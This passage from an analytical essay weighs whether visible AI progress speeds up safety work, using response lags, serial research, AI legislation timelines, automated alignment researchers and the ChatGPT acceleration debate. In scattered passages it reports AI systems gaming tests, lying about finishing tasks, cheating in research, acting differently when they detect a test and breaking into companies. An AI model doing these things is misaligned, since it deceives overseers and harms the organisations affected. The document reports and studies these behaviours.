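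People also have to find out about an incident before they can respond to it. Google's model broke into the three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* made inquiries. The 2026 break-ins did limited damage as far as anyone has reported, and companies found them largely because they were running tests. Later systems may be harder to catch this way. Rodriguez reports that, about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would not produce the bad publicity or the small, early incidents that prompted the 2026 response.

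## Which safety work can be hurried, and which needs years?

When an AI system alarms people, they still have to raise money, hire researchers, run experiments or pass laws before the alarm makes anyone safer. The earlier calculations mostly left out this response lag, so safety effort changed as soon as capability did. A lag makes acceleration worse for safety, and how much worse depends on whether extra people can make up for lost years.

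### Adding a lag to the example

Suppose the five levels of AI capability prompt the same 100, 130, 170, 220 and 290 researcher-years of safety work as before, but a year late. In the first year, the field does the 77 researcher-years prompted by the AI that came before the first level. Over the next four years it does 100, 130, 170 and 220, which brings the five-year total to 697. The 290 prompted by the fifth level come in the sixth year, when AI is already dangerous.

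If AI skips the first level, the field loses the 100 researcher-years that this level would have prompted, which is 14% of the total. Without a lag it lost 11%. (The loss of 130 mentioned earlier for a one-year lag is also 14%, because that sum kept the total at 910.)

| Response lag | Total safety work | Loss from an early shift | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 910 | 100 | 11% |
| 1 year | 697 | 100 | 14% |
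| 2 years | 536 | 100 | 19% |
| 3 years | 412 | 100 | 24% |
| 4 years | 317 | 100 | 32% |

With a longer lag, less of the large, late response arrives in time to count, so the same 100 researcher-years make up a larger share of the work the field completes. A one-year lag also increases the loss from a uniform speed-up from 20% to 24%.

Jumps near the end reduce safety work the most. If AI skips the fourth level and the lag is one year, the field loses the 220 researcher-years that level would have prompted, or 32% of its total. The fifth level still alarms people, but they have no time to act on it. With a two-year lag, the field loses 32% if AI skips any one of the last three levels.

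### Work that has to happen in order

Some research is *parallel*, meaning that more people can finish it sooner. For example, fifty teams can each test a different model for the same flaw. Other research is *serial*, meaning that each step depends on the result of the one before, so adding people doesn't speed it up much.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *A note about differential technological development* that alignment is short of serial time. In his toy model, aligning a very advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 form four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join. If advanced AI is 26 years away and something brings it forward by two years, none of the four projects finishes in time, even if researchers complete all the parallel work.

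Soares classes the study of how current systems behave as mostly parallel work, since many people can make such observations at once. He classes theories of minds and of optimisation as serial work. From the history of mathematics and physics, he thinks a field sometimes builds on subtly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in them but not attached to them, finds better ones. If alignment has to go through three such generations, he doesn't think five years will be enough, however important the field looks by then.

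Soares also imagines a capabilities researcher who makes an argument much like the salience argument. This researcher says that there may be few years left once AI is nearly dangerous, but many more researcher-years, because the best minds will turn to alignment when they have a misaligned system in front of them. Soares doubts that the world will react so sensibly. His main answer is that alignment would still fail even if the researcher were right about all of this, because adding people can't fit 25 years of thinking into five.

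This objection is to premise 4, not premise 1. Premise 4 is that safety effort moved earlier is as good as the effort it replaces. For a serial project that has already started, a year lost in 2018 counts as much as a year lost in 2028, even if a hundred times as many people are at work in 2028. But if nobody begins the 25-year projects until AI looks impressive, an early shift moves their start and the deadline by the same amount, and they lose no time. Soares's institute had been working on alignment theory long before language models impressed anyone, so the work he cared about did lose time.

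One reader objected that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering speeds up a lot with more people, as it does in wartime. Another answered that engineers can help only after someone has worked out how to align a powerful AI in principle, and that nobody has. A third reader thought Soares was right only if success requires a complete theory of alignment. If rougher methods are good enough to align the next model, researchers could use each aligned model to help align its successor and stay slightly ahead.

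The disagreement depends on that last point, and nobody can settle it yet. Most current work is clearly parallel. Alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards alone make up about two-fifths of the safety papers at the main conferences. But that share only reflects what researchers are doing, not what the field needs. A surge of interest probably shifts the field further towards parallel work either way, because newcomers can start on it right away.

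Better tools can also turn serial work into parallel work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that technological progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the technology for dividing up and coordinating the work. In its example, engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive have to find, build and test improvements in several rounds, and adding engineers doesn't remove the time those rounds take. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. A good benchmark similarly lets many alignment teams try to fix the same measured failure at once, but Soares's theoretical questions have no comparable tool.

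### How long people and laws take

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, traced the careers of 2.3 million scientists in six natural sciences. They estimated that newcomers take 8.7 years on average to lead their first research project, or 7.3 years if they use AI in their research. At that pace, people who entered AI safety in 2023 because of ChatGPT would begin leading projects between 2030 and 2032.

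People probably advance faster in machine learning than in biology or geology, and newcomers do useful work long before they lead anything. But they need supervisors, and the number of supervisors today depends on how many people entered the field years ago. This part of safety effort therefore follows calendar time, even if every newcomer joined because of a visible advance such as a chatbot.

Publication adds a much shorter delay. NeurIPS 2023 took place about seven months after its submission deadline, and the other two main conferences have a similar gap. Most authors post a preprint before the conference, so the delay matters more to people counting papers than to researchers who need the results.

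Laws usually take longer, though the time varies a great deal. These three apply to developers of the most advanced models:

| Law | Proposed | Became law | First duties on these developers | Time from proposal to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 9 months |
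| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | February 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 11 months |

The EU's act also has rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The last rules will take effect more than seven years after the European Commission proposed the act.

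New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in eleven weeks, but the rest of the process took longer. Open States, a site that tracks state bills, shows the Senate bill going to committee on 27 March 2025 and passing both houses on 12 June. It didn't reach the governor until 9 December. She signed it ten days later, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the final version as narrower and less punitive than the one that passed in June. Legislators then spent until March 2026 on amendments that brought the law closer to California's, as AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) records. Developers have until January 2027 to prepare.

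Illinois moved faster still, probably taking five months from proposal to signature. The bill that passed, SB 315, dates from January 2025, but it began as a change to a law on predatory loans, and Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that the Senate later replaced its entire text. The AI safety proposal more likely dates from 3 February 2026, when the same sponsor filed a separate bill with the same name, listed in FastDemocracy's *AI Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July.

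Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the Illinois bill passed the House unanimously and that its House sponsor cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason for the law. But the bill was filed in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the model can at most have helped a bill that already existed. A later law can also pass quickly when others have already done the slow work, and the Illinois legislators could copy most of their text from California and New York. California's own first attempt had been vetoed in 2024.

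Illinois's most demanding AI safety rule does not take effect until 2028. Starting in January 2027, developers must disclose information to the state and protect whistleblowers, but the duties to adopt a safety framework and undergo yearly independent audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this gives companies time to build compliance programmes. Auditors need the time too. During the debate, an industry group complained that there are no national standards for judging whether a company complies.

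January 2028 will be 23 months after the February filing. If the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps changing about every seven weeks, a dozen or so models will have led it by then. The audits will check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. A policy director who helped shape the bill pointed out that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something dangerous.

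### Why late work may be worth more

Christiano, by contrast, guessed that late safety work is worth more than ten times as much as most early work. He allowed that the gap in average value might be smaller, presumably because a few early projects were worth far more than the rest. He also thought he might well decide in retrospect that really good safety work began only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks directly.

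Some recent results depend on strong models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites company reports on how models behave when given impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about finishing the task in 29% of samples. Nobody could have studied this in a model too weak to attempt the task. Researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. That experiment needed agents able to work in teams.

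A reader of Soares's post gave an older example from *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside a model. Researchers can mostly make sense of the features learned by a large image-recognition network, but not those learned by a small network trained on handwritten digits. If the small network had been the best one available, interpretability researchers would have had little to work on.

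These cases support the direction of Christiano's claim much better than his factor of ten, which nobody has measured. They also leave out how early thinking helped the late experiments. Researchers had described reward hacking by 2016, years before any language model could cheat on a coding test, so later researchers knew what to look for.

Even if he is right about the factor of ten, the people who do the valuable late work have to be ready when the strong models arrive. Someone who needs three years of training and enters the field two years before dangerous AI misses the most productive period. The high value of late work therefore makes early recruitment more valuable too.

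### When AI does the safety research

AI systems that do safety research themselves could remove much of the lag. They don't need eight years of training, and a company can run thousands of them as soon as it has the model and the computing power. Safety effort would then rise directly with capability, whether or not the public had noticed. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic notes that its models already help to build their successors and asks whether they can speed up alignment research as much.

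*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes an early attempt, from the spring of 2026, to automate alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also wrote that alignment had far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If so, extra labour of any kind would help.

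*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study, followed in August. It covered ten known failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with users against the facts), reward hacking, and *jailbreaks* (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of past research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. If an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results on a forum and built on one another's.

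Chen and colleagues tried hard to rule out gains that didn't reflect real improvement. The agents never saw the test questions, couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model, and had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They then tried the leading method for each of the ten failures on a benchmark that the agents didn't know existed, and it beat the untrained model every time. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

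Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people submitted one idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A more informative result is probably that agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and each person cost $150 an hour.

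In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. This result matters more for the future than the small-model results, because a company would want to use a model it already trusts to align a stronger one.

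The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in two-thirds of those cases they resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the results that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They didn't test whether the gains survive further training on other tasks. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which includes "well-characterized", fits the evidence better, because an agent can only improve a score that somebody has already worked out how to measure.

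The main reason to expect AI to speed up capability research first is that its results are easier to check. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, point out that capability researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model will do something harmful once it is in use, and they can't safely find out by trying. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well these predict what the powerful model will do.

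People often judge such questions badly, and Bowkis and colleagues think that handing the work to AI would make the mistakes harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a thousand studies that agree may be little better evidence than one. Even if no agent sabotages anything, a company could end up with a large and convincing body of evidence that its next model is safe when it isn't.

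Chen and colleagues have a related worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but more serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Capability research may eventually face the same delay, since it takes a long time to find out whether a model has become better at month-long projects, but until then it gets quicker feedback.

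If AI systems at the fifth level of the five-level example do as much safety research as all the human researchers, they add 290 researcher-years and, ignoring the lag, raise total safety work to 1,200. An early shift now loses only 8% of that total, while skipping the fifth level loses 580 researcher-years, or 48%. If AI speeds up capability research so much that the fifth level lasts six months, the automated researchers would have to work at three times their original rate to keep the total at 1,200.

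In those figures, a machine's researcher-year counts as much as a person's, which is least likely to be true for the theoretical work Soares had in mind. Automated researchers might do the steps of that work faster, because they don't sleep and can read far more. But there is no benchmark for a new theory of how minds pursue goals, so people would have to check it, and they might need years to understand it.

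## Does visible capability draw more effort into building AI than into safety?

Impressive AI attracts investors and rival companies as well as safety researchers. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) dates the AI boom from the launch of ChatGPT and notes that AI-related sales at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose more than fourfold in 2023. That year, the largest donor to AI safety made smaller technical grants than in 2022.

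If publicity raises yearly safety effort by a quarter, total safety work still falls if the extra investment shortens AI's remaining development time by more than a fifth. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports a blunter version of this objection from people in the industry, who said that the race to lead in AI may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

### What did releasing ChatGPT cost?

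Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised the objection in a comment on Christiano's January 2023 post. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of its success to RLHF, the training method that Christiano helped develop.

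Christiano doubted that the money was extra. He thought people would soon have noticed what language models could do even without ChatGPT, so the better question was how much money it had brought forward, and by how long. Ten billion dollars that arrives four months early speeds up AI much less than ten billion that would otherwise never have arrived.

Habryka based his figure on an estimate that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, including what companies such as Google and Microsoft spend internally. He guessed that such totals vary by about half from year to year, and that products like ChatGPT account for about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that. Another reader thought the total was far too high, and calculated that a company investing $50 billion a year would be paying for about 55,000 people to work on AI, when the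 big technology companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each.

If Habryka's percentages are right, a smaller total for AI investment would shrink the $10 billion but leave ChatGPT's contribution at 2–5%. Christiano was probably willing to accept that proportion once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting. He thought an increase of that size would bring powerful AI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. Overall, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have slowed AI by one to four weeks.

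Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would speed up powerful AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building artificial general intelligence. Multiplying Christiano's week or two by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate seems to come from a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than either of them could see. They ended up close to agreement about the money but still differed about fivefold on its effect.

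### Would someone else have done it?

The answer also depends on what rivals would have done. Habryka pointed out that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other capabilities-focused company had set up its own RLHF training except Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. He took this to mean that nobody else was about to build the same thing.

Christiano thought RLHF was bound to be developed, and expected that John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's earlier work. He also thought a model trained to imitate good example conversations would have had a very similar effect on the public. Habryka didn't find the Schulman example convincing, because Schulman cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. As evidence, he wanted to see RLHF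 teams at companies with no connection to Christiano's circle.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that insulted and threatened some users. Habryka relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the alternatives weren't good enough to sell. Someone else replied that Microsoft had done the training badly, since older models trained without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as the Bing chatbot did. One botched product is some evidence, but it can't settle whether a careful company could have managed without RLHF.

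Whether others would have invented RLHF is a separate question from whether they would have released a chatbot. OpenAI already had the method in 2022, and GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Even if Habryka was right about the method, ChatGPT's release probably brought public awareness of AI forward by months rather than years, which favours Christiano's smaller estimate.

Habryka was more worried about the number of companies in the race than about dates. He thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the leading AI labs, and that regulation would be much harder to pass if both were racing. Another reader thought regulation might become easier to pass, because large companies often welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford, and a sudden wave of AI products might frighten the public into wanting them.

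### Conjecture's case

Conjecture took Habryka's doubt about inevitability further in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, published a few weeks after Christiano's post. It argued that markets become efficient only when many informed people compete, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure. An idea that seemed obvious to an insider could therefore go unused for a long time. Conjecture added that if every alignment researcher excused small accelerations by saying someone else would soon have caused them, the accelerations would quickly add up.

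Conjecture also questioned whether today's kind of AI was inevitable. In its reply to Christiano, it said that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had settled the field's direction by drawing attention to scaling (training ever larger general-purpose models on more data). Without them, researchers might have concentrated on hand-written symbolic rules, or on many small networks that each solve part of a problem. Conjecture thought most of these alternatives would be safer, but accepted that some would be worse, such as systems trained purely by trial and error without language.

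If that is right, an impressive demonstration can change what kind of AI gets built as well as when it arrives, and estimates of the weeks lost don't include that effect. The claim is also very hard to test. Christiano had told Habryka that the two of them persistently disagreed about how much technology depends on fundamentals and how much on chance, and Christiano and Conjecture disagree about the same thing. By 2023, though, the direction of AI development was set, so this part of the objection applies more to the releases of 2019 and 2020 than to ChatGPT.

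Conjecture also warned that the world rewards arguments for building AI. It said that investors' money, prestige and publishable papers all go to capabilities work. It added that any group can advance capabilities without asking the others, so the most optimistic group tends to decide for everyone. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that his experience was different. He thought many alignment researchers felt pressure from their peers to work on safety and stay away from capabilities.

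The most awkward point for the salience claim comes from an unnamed commenter under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, who wrote that greater awareness of AI risk had arguably backfired in the past because some of the people it reached channelled their concern into building AI faster. The recent wave of start-ups gives this some support. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 new AI laboratories that raised a combined $23 billion over two years. The most prominent, Safe Superintelligence, was founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and has reportedly raised $8 billion, more than four times what the main safety donors expect to give in 2026. Its stated aim is to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them.

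Most of the 29 laboratories weren't founded because of AI risk, and some of Safe Superintelligence's spending may fund good safety work. Some people also leave capabilities work because they are alarmed. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* describes Robert O'Callahan, an engineer who resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. But the effect of a few resignations is small compared with $23 billion.

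Christiano agreed that capability investment rises along with safety investment, but said he had already included this in his estimate that a year's apparent progress brings powerful AI forward by half a year. The half-year covers any effect that extra investors and rivals have on the date, so anyone who accepts it and then subtracts more for investment is counting the same harm twice.

This accounting is correct, but its result depends entirely on the half-year figure, which was a guess. It also counts only the harms of dangerous AI arriving earlier. More companies that are less careful, or stronger lobbying against regulation, would be harmful even if dangerous AI arrived on the same day.

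### Which side has grown faster?

Comparing safety and capabilities by people, money or papers gives different results. The table shows growth per year, so 1.3× means growth of 30% a year.

| | Safety | Building AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.3× (technical staff), 1.4× (all staff) | 1.3× to 1.4× (capability researchers), 1.4× to 3× (whole companies) |
| Money | 2.4× (the two largest donors of 2023) | 1.6× (cloud companies' capital spending), 3× (OpenAI's computing), 4× (Anthropic's computing) |
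| Conference papers | 2.5× (AI safety), 1.5× (a broader definition) | 1.3× to 1.4× (all accepted papers) |

The safety staff figures cover 2022 to 2025 and come from McAleese's two counts. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30–40% a year, slightly faster than technical safety staff. Another reader noticed that McAleese's later count raised his figures for earlier years, and suggested that he might still be missing a third to a half of the field. If he tends to miss newer groups, safety has grown faster than the table shows.

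Whole companies have grown much faster than either group of researchers. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, according to The Information. It must have had over 4,000 by March 2026, when it planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 within the year, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026). *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts staff growth at 1.4× a year for Google DeepMind and, if Epoch AI's staff data are right, 1.7× for OpenAI and 3× for Anthropic. But company totals include safety staff and many people who don't make AI more capable. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs were the largest category of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Comparing only researchers is fairer, and there the two sides are roughly level.

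For money, the answer depends on whose spending counts as building AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In 2023, the two largest safety donors gave about 18 cents for every dollar Anthropic spent on computing. In 2026 they expect to give under 3 cents per dollar at Anthropic's latest rate of spending, or about 4.5 cents with the other main donors included.

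The big cloud companies, which build most of the data centres, started from a much larger base. Epoch AI finds that their capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release and projects that it will reach $770 billion in 2026. The two donors' giving has grown about thirteenfold since 2023, so safety funding has grown faster than the industry as a whole but more slowly than the companies that build the strongest models. The comparison with those companies is probably the better one, because they matter more to how soon dangerous AI arrives.

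The comparison still overstates the gap, because much of the computing serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. The donors' totals also leave out what companies and governments spend on safety themselves. An unverified estimate on the wiki page *Safety Spending at Scale* puts all safety spending in 2025 at $0.7–1.25 billion, over half of it inside AI companies. That total was growing by 35–50% a year, much more slowly than Anthropic's or OpenAI's computing budget. Governments spend less than companies on safety. Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year and its American counterpart $10 million, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion piece in Mint.

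Paper counts clearly point the other way, with safety making up a growing share of research. In the conference count described earlier, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1% to 6% between 2022 and 2025. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a separate count, found a similar rise, from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while research on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. The rise is much smaller under a broader definition of safety. *Brainrot* (2026) counted about 600 safety papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025, but their share of the total rose only from 9% to 12%.

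Safety's share of published research rose while donations to it fell behind the budgets of the leading AI companies. Both can happen because a safety paper may need a few people and modest computing power, whereas a leading model needs billions of dollars. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best capability research secret, so safety's share of conference papers probably overstates its share of all research.

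Publicity attracts money to capabilities more reliably than to safety, because anyone who expects a profit can invest in capabilities, while safety depends on donors and governments. For example, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety work in China has almost no money, though the country has 539 billionaires and many talented people who would like to do such work. Chinese law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, which makes independent groups hard to fund.

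Funding for AI safety also depends on the AI boom it is meant to balance. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another commenter suggested that a fall in donations might be fine in that case, because slower AI progress would make the money less urgent.

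### When the ratio matters

Whether it matters that effort on capabilities grows faster than effort on safety depends on what safety work has to achieve. If a fixed set of problems must be solved before AI becomes dangerous, safety researchers need to do a fixed amount of work, and the number of people building AI matters only because they shorten the time available. Soares's toy model of alignment has such a requirement, of 1,000 person-years.

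On that view, ChatGPT's release looks like a fairly small setback for safety, even on Habryka's figures. In the five-level example, losing 16 weeks from the busiest level removes 89 of the 910 researcher-years, and an 11% rise in effort over the remaining time would make up for it. After ChatGPT, safety's share of papers was about twice its old trend. If an eighth of that increase was lasting extra work that ChatGPT caused, the field gained more effort than it lost.

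Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives another reason to care about the amount. In this model, a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk from later systems. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best rule that Gan tested, which also cuts capability research, lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. A boom that brings in customers therefore also increases the computing power that a company could move to safety. The 75% is an assumption, and with a starting risk of 25% the same policy lowers the risk to 14%.

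But safety work can also have to keep up with ever stronger systems. Suppose each leading model needs 50 researcher-years of testing and repairs, and companies release four such models a year. The field then needs 200 researcher-years annually. If new investment doubles the number of releases while safety effort rises by half, from 200 to 300 researcher-years, the field does more work than before but falls 100 short of the 400 it now needs. Much of today's work on jailbreaks and dangerous-capability tests has to be repeated for each new model, because it can fail in ways that the last one didn't.

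Even in a contest, safety work has to keep up with AI capabilities, not company budgets. Anthropic's computing bill has quadrupled each year, while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a steady 14 points a year. The need for safety work might therefore grow much more slowly than spending. But nobody knows how much harder a model becomes to keep safe with each extra point, and the last few points before AI becomes dangerous could add far more difficulty than earlier ones.

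Election spending is one area where funds that favour AI safety gained on their opponents after AI became a prominent issue. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, began with more than $100 million from investors and an OpenAI co-founder. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the fund received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while pro-safety funds became a major force.

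A higher ratio of safety researchers has a cost as well, because their work can make AI more capable. Christiano estimated that cost by multiplying three numbers:

A × B × C

A is the number of safety researchers as a fraction of all AI researchers, which he put at 1–10%. B is how much they speed up capabilities compared with people who work on capabilities directly, which he guessed was 10%. C is his ratio of about 10 between the harm of a month's faster capabilities and the good of a month's faster safety research. Multiplying the three gives a harm equal to 1–10% of the value of the safety work, and he thought the lower end was more realistic.

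He reported that many people in the safety community put B closer to 100%. If they are right and safety researchers make up 8% of the field, as their share of recent papers might suggest, the side effects would cancel about 80% of the benefit.

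## Does the argument favour faster progress now?

If safety effort follows visible capability, losing a year matters little when nobody is thinking about safety and a lot when many people are working on it. The same argument can therefore support speeding AI up at one date and slowing it down a few years later, so people who accept it have to say when the change came.

### When acceleration turned harmful

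Christiano put the change at around GPT-3, in 2020. In his 2023 exchange with Conjecture, he said the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. He guessed that AI would then have reached its early-2023 level in 2018. After that, progress would have been slower, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements and been doing bigger training runs. Society would have had more time to respond, and researchers would have done more good safety work.

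In Christiano's story, GPT-3 arrives ten years early but the 2023 level of AI arrives only five years early. AI therefore takes eight years to get from GPT-3 to its early-2023 level, when it actually took less than three. The world loses ten years in which language models could do very little and gains about five in which people could study models like GPT-3.

It is less clear that people would have used those years. Safety's share of papers at the main conferences didn't rise in the year after the real GPT-3 came out, and in 2010 the field had hardly any funders, supervisors or training programmes. People might have done little safety work in the first few of the eight years. But eight years is long enough to train new researchers, which makes this a better trade than bringing ChatGPT forward by a few years and changing nothing else. The scenario is only a thought experiment, since the network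 design that GPT-3 uses dates from 2017.

Conjecture agreed that progress had turned from good to bad, but dated the change to GPT-2, in 2019, or to some similar event that made today's approach to AI dominant. That is only about a year from Christiano's date, but his depends on how much use people were making of each year, while Conjecture's depends on when the field committed to large general-purpose models, which Conjecture considers one of the worse options for safety. By that reasoning, releasing GPT-3 in 2010 would have committed the field to a bad approach nine years sooner.

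Forethought suggests that today's approach might instead be unusually safe. Models that learn from human writing understand human values in depth, which should make it easier to train them to act on those values. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games would have no such understanding. If that is right, Christiano's early GPT-3 would have done little harm by settling the field's direction.

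By 2023 Christiano thought faster progress was probably harmful on balance, though less harmful than people would guess if they ignored the time it gives back later. He also thought it fairly likely that he would later decide faster progress in 2023 had helped, because the best safety work had needed stronger systems.

His own estimates suggest that it does. If the world gets back half of each lost year, faster progress breaks even once later years are worth twice as much as present ones, and he thought most existing safety work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done near the end. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that acceleration in 2023 was clearly beneficial. But he allowed that the average gap could be smaller than tenfold. He also said that faster progress could do significant harm if dangerous AI was very near, presumably because there would be little time left to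 get the half-year back.

### Would a 2027 arrival find the world unprepared?

Forethought's January 2026 note compares what would happen if AI fully automated AI research at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It predicts that governments would have done little about safety in the 2027 case and that there would be more preparation by the later dates. Several of its reasons amount to the claim that safety effort follows calendar time. The effective altruism community, from which many safety donors and researchers come, has grown by 10–25% a year. The later dates would also give governments and philanthropists longer to notice the risk, and science, philosophy and mathematics another eight to eighteen years to advance.

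If safety effort grows at those rates from the start of 2026, the ten years to the end of 2035 would produce 8 to 15 times as much work as the two years to the end of 2027. The salience claim implies a smaller gap. If the slower path stretches every stage of AI development equally, each stage lasts five times as long and the field does five times as much work. So even someone who fully accepts the salience claim should expect the 2027 world to have had only a fifth as much preparation as the 2035 world.

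The salience claim matters more for the final months. AI that is about to automate AI research would look equally impressive in 2027 and in 2035, so if the claim holds, yearly effort just before it arrives should be equally high in either year. Forethought's picture of a government still spending little would then need another explanation, such as a long response lag.

By December 2026, with about a year to go, the picture still looked mostly right. The US government had a voluntary accord with the AI companies and had agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither country had accepted binding limits. Donors had responded much more than governments and planned to give about three times as much as in 2025. Forethought had also expected something like this. In its 2027 scenario, the safety community is rich but can't spend most of its money well in time, because starting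 projects and training researchers takes too long.

Some of Forethought's reasons don't depend on the calendar claim. It thinks the obstacles that delay AI would probably also slow the last stage of its development, which is when extra time is most valuable if the salience claim is right. It also estimates that the future would be 30–50% better if AI research is automated by 2035 rather than 2027, assuming people keep control of AI. That gap comes mainly from a higher risk in 2027 that a handful of people seize power, which has little to do with the number of safety researchers. Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have reversed the result.

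Forethought was mainly asking where people should direct their efforts. Few people would be working on a 2027 crisis, so each would count for more. It therefore finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately should plan for short timelines, while donors should plan for dates nearer 2035. If the salience claim is right, governments and newcomers would also start working on the problem before a 2027 crisis, and the early researchers would have less of an advantage.

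### Amodei's extra year or two

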